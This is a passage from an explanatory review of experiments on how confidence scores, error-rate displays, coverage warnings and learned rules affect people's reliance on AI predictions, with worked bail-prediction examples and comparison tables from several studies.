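### High confidence where the data are thin

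Suppose a court's model predicts whether defendants will miss court from their number of prior arrests, using this formula (the numbers are invented):

chance of missing court = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 − 0.3 × arrests))

| Prior arrests | Similar people in the training data | Chance of missing court | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 12% | Will come | 88% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 38% | Will come | 62% |
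| 10 | 200 | 73% | Will miss | 73% |
| 20 | 0 | 98% | Will miss | 98% |

The model's confidence is highest for the defendant with 20 arrests, who is unlike anyone in its training data. The prediction changes from "will come" to "will miss" at about seven arrests, and confidence rises with distance from that point, even beyond the range of the training data. A coverage check would flag this defendant. The model's 98% confidence could still be correct if the trend continues beyond the data. But if courts closely supervise people with that many arrests, most of them might come to court, and the model would be wrong despite its high confidence.

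### Better calibration without better answers

In the census experiments by Zhang and colleagues, seeing the model's confidence scores changed when people followed the model but did not make their final answers more accurate. The researchers described the score as the model's record on similar people, although it was the model's estimated probability. That wording was reasonable here because they had checked that these probabilities matched actual outcomes very closely.

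The effect on calibration did not depend on seeing the model's prediction. Half the participants decided whether to hand each case to the model without seeing its prediction, and they too handed over more cases when its confidence was high.

The choice of cases also made it easier for the scores to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues picked equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw many more low-confidence predictions than they would in normal use. This lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 75%, leaving participants more errors to correct.

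In the second experiment, the attribute charts had no detectable effect on calibration, and people who saw them switched to the model's answer significantly less often than people who saw confidence scores. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among people who saw scores, charts or neither.

The training and test profiles came from a random split of the same census data. The experiment therefore shows how people use accurate confidence scores, but not what happens when scores are too high on unfamiliar cases. Zhang and colleagues also point out that users who see only scores must work out for themselves where the model tends to fail. They suggest that researchers try describing those areas explicitly.

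### A second model that predicts the first one's mistakes

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. It was 80% accurate on new cases. They then replaced each person's income in the same training records with a label for whether the forest had been right, and trained a single decision tree on those labels. The tree sorts people into groups through a series of questions about their attributes. For each group, the researchers calculated how often the forest was right.

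In principle, the questions that lead to a group show where the forest errs and give some idea why. But the full tree had 517 nodes, and Behzad and colleagues thought that showing it, or even one person's path through it, would overwhelm people. The experiment in effect tested another kind of confidence score, because participants saw only two percentages beside each prediction, such as an overall accuracy of 80% and an accuracy of 82.5% for "similar individuals". They did not learn who counted as similar or why the forest might be wrong.

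The tree was also only 66% accurate at telling the forest's correct predictions from its mistakes. One likely reason is that the tree learned from records the forest had been trained on. The forest was right on 90% of those records, compared with 80% of new ones, so its mistakes on its training records may not have been typical.

The study had 272 participants. Each judged 40 people after ten practice cases, and learned after every decision whether it was correct.

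| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without a model. They also did slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by always following the model. The first comparison is a little uncertain because the researchers recruited the group without a model separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

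The forest was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these so that on half of them the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, a useful hint that something might be wrong. On the other half, both were misleadingly high. The table compares the odds that people followed a prediction (the chance of following it divided by the chance of not following it) with the odds for people who saw only predictions:

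| Type of prediction | With confidence score | With accuracy for similar people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.1 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| Wrong, with a low figure | 0.6 times as high | 0.6 times as high |
| Wrong, with a high figure | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

All these differences were statistically significant. People relied on the figures whether or not they were helpful, so a misleading figure led to more over-reliance than no figure. This roughly cancelled out the drop in over-reliance from helpful figures, and reliance on wrong predictions didn't change significantly overall. Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to have come from people following more of the correct predictions.

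Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing the confidence score, but the difference was not significant. They also chose only cases in which both figures were on the same side of 80%. This made the formats easier to compare but excluded cases in which users could have learned from one figure that the other was wrong.

### Rules for ignoring the model

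Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, described regions to users in words. Their method looks for cases in which people use a model badly, which aren't always the cases in which the model errs most. First, 25 people judged images with and without the model's help, and the researchers recorded when they used its answer. A program then searched for groups of similar images in which a simple rule, either to use the model's answer or to ignore it, would most improve on what people already did. It scored each rule as follows:

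gain = errors in the region with people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule

Suppose a region contains 100 photographs of highways at night. The model is right on 60 of them, and people working alone are right on 80. If people follow the model on a random half and judge the rest themselves, they get about 70 right, so a rule to ignore the model would get them ten more right. But if people alone are right on only 50, the better rule is to follow the model, even though it is wrong on 40 photographs. The method therefore takes into account whether users would do better without the model, which a coverage warning or an error rate doesn't.

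A language model then wrote a description of each region from captions of images inside and outside it. The program looked for counterexamples, such as an image outside the region that fitted the description, and the language model revised its text. In one case, this narrowed the description from highways at night to uncongested highways at night.

Participants learned the rules in short lessons. They judged an image, found out whether they and the model were right, and then saw a description of the region, the recommended rule, how accurate people and the model were there, and more examples. In some conditions, the rule also appeared on screen as a recommendation during the test.

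In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model.

| Condition | Traffic lights correct | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With the model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
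| With the model and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With the model, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Only the lessons on traffic lights led to a significant improvement over having the model alone. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons on the questions didn't help because the model was so much better than people and explained its answers convincingly.

Practice may account for some of the gain on traffic lights. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different method, without descriptions or rules, and scored 80.4%. With about 50 people in each condition, that is too close to the 82.6% scored by the group given rules to show that the rules themselves made the difference.

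Some of the descriptions were also too vague to identify a region. One described city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs, which would fit most photographs taken from a car. A description such as "defendants under 25" is much easier to apply, but a program that searches for regions may not find one that people can describe so simply.

Everyone who used the model, including people who had no lessons, first saw a card about it. The card named the source of the training data and gave the accuracy of people and of the model, including on groups of cases where the model did unusually well or badly. So for traffic lights, detailed lessons improved on a card that already disclosed something about the training data. Nobody had the lessons without the card, so the experiment can't show whether the information about the data helped.

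### A statement of limits, with a familiarity score for everyone

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a general statement of limits on 418 people in the UK. Participants assessed a model's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw the image, a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a map of the areas that most influenced the model. They also saw a reliability score from 0 to 100, which measured how well the image matched the model's training data. Everyone therefore received information about coverage, and only the introduction to the system varied:

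| Introduction | What it included |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change the prediction |

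None of these differences concerned the training data. The limitation was that the model could respond to changes in a photograph that were unrelated to the lesion.

The melanoma score and the reliability score sometimes differed widely. One image had a melanoma score of 98 but a reliability score of only 11. Someone who saw only the melanoma score might consider the diagnosis nearly certain, but the low reliability score was a good reason for caution. Ratings of such cases could show whether people use information about coverage to correct a confident prediction. Ventura and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they suggest it as a further use of their public data.

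After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They did not decide whether to accept it, so the study measured trust rather than reliance. The three ratings were highly correlated (.87 to .93), and Ventura and colleagues combined the first two. Participants also completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole.

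To measure calibration, the researchers calculated how far each participant's ratings were, on average, from six benchmarks of the model's performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases the participant had seen. The limitations group and the low-information group differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for the combined trust rating and on four for estimated accuracy. The questionnaire showed no significant effect on calibration, and whether the examples were positive or negative made no clear difference.

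This effect is hard to attribute to the statement of limits, because the limitations group also saw two example predictions that the low-information group did not. The limitations group's average trust rating was also not significantly different from that of the full-disclosure group, which saw the same types of examples without the statement.

People in the limitations group also trusted the predictions more than those in the low-information group, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. They may have taken the openness as a good sign, as some of Anik and Bunt's participants did. A rise from 67 to 73 improves calibration if the benchmark is 80 but worsens it if the benchmark is 60. The measure uses each person's average over all 15 cases, so it can't show whether people trusted the wrong predictions less than the right ones.

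Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that trust became better calibrated with experience, although the statistical models they used to test this were too unreliable to report. They suggest that the experiment may have been too short. Another likely reason is that participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so seeing more predictions couldn't teach them where the model erred.

Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that the set mattered more than the introduction. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the introduction explained about 3%. But much of this difference could arise even if people ignored the quality of the predictions, because the model's accuracy varied between sets. If everyone had rated every case at 70, their ratings would still have been closer to the model's accuracy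 in some sets than in others. The set explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about 5%.

### Seeing mistakes without a pattern

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, gave people direct feedback on a model's mistakes. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a model that was 80% accurate. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a "debugging" exercise on eight other reviews, half of which came with wrong advice. They said whether the advice was right, corrected the highlighted words that served as its explanation, and then received feedback.

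The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the model's accuracy or make their reliance more appropriate:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after correct advice (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Correct first answers kept against wrong advice (RSR) | 64% | 61% |

RAIR and RSR summed to about 100% before the exercise and 91% after it, so participants showed little ability to tell good advice from bad at either point. They seem to have trusted the advice less in general after the exercise, which made their answers worse because the model was better at the task than they were. The changes did not differ significantly from those in a group that skipped the exercise, so some of the decline may have had other causes, such as fatigue.

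The exercise showed people that the model made mistakes and how its explanations could mislead, but it didn't identify a type of review on which the model was usually wrong. In the study by He and colleagues, reliance fell most noticeably among people who saw the wrong advice first. The researchers warn that showing a system's weaknesses early can leave a bad first impression.

### When a measured error rate doesn't fit the case

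An error rate is more useful than a description of the data if it comes from enough similar cases with known outcomes. For example, Liu and colleagues' bail model was almost as accurate on the gender missing from its training data, which only a count of errors could show.

Collecting the outcomes can take a long time. If the true accuracy for defendants under 25 is 67%, a court needs about 85 outcomes to estimate it to within ten percentage points, and about 340 to estimate it to within five. The outcomes must also come from cases the model wasn't trained on. Mozannar and colleagues call this crucial, because otherwise designers might overestimate the model's performance. A court can also measure the error rate only for the defendants it released.

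A coverage warning can be produced without outcome data, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong. Giving users both the warning and an error rate helps most when the error rate comes from a group that doesn't really include the case. Suppose a court sorts defendants into those under 35 and those 35 or older. It tests the model only on people aged 25 or older, and finds that the model is right for 90% of the younger group. When a 19-year-old arrives, the system puts them in that group and displays "90% accurate for similar people". The true figure for defendants under 25 is 67%, but nothing on the screen would make a judge doubt the 90%.

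A decision tree trained on a model's mistakes has the same weakness, because it puts every new case, however unusual, in some group. More detailed groups would help only if they included enough outcomes for people under 25. Without those outcomes, the court could tell the judge that the 90% figure comes from people aged 25 to 34. This describes the cases used to measure errors, not the training data, but it serves the same purpose by showing the judge that the figure doesn't cover a 19-year-old.

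None of these five studies gives some users information about the training data and tells others where the model errs, then compares how the two groups use its predictions. A direct test would need four groups: one shown coverage information, one shown a measured error rate, one shown both and one shown neither. All four would judge the same familiar and unfamiliar cases, and the researchers would count how many correct and wrong predictions each group followed. The test should include cases such as the 19-year-old with a misleading 90%, because coverage information could still improve decisions in those cases after users have seen an error rate.
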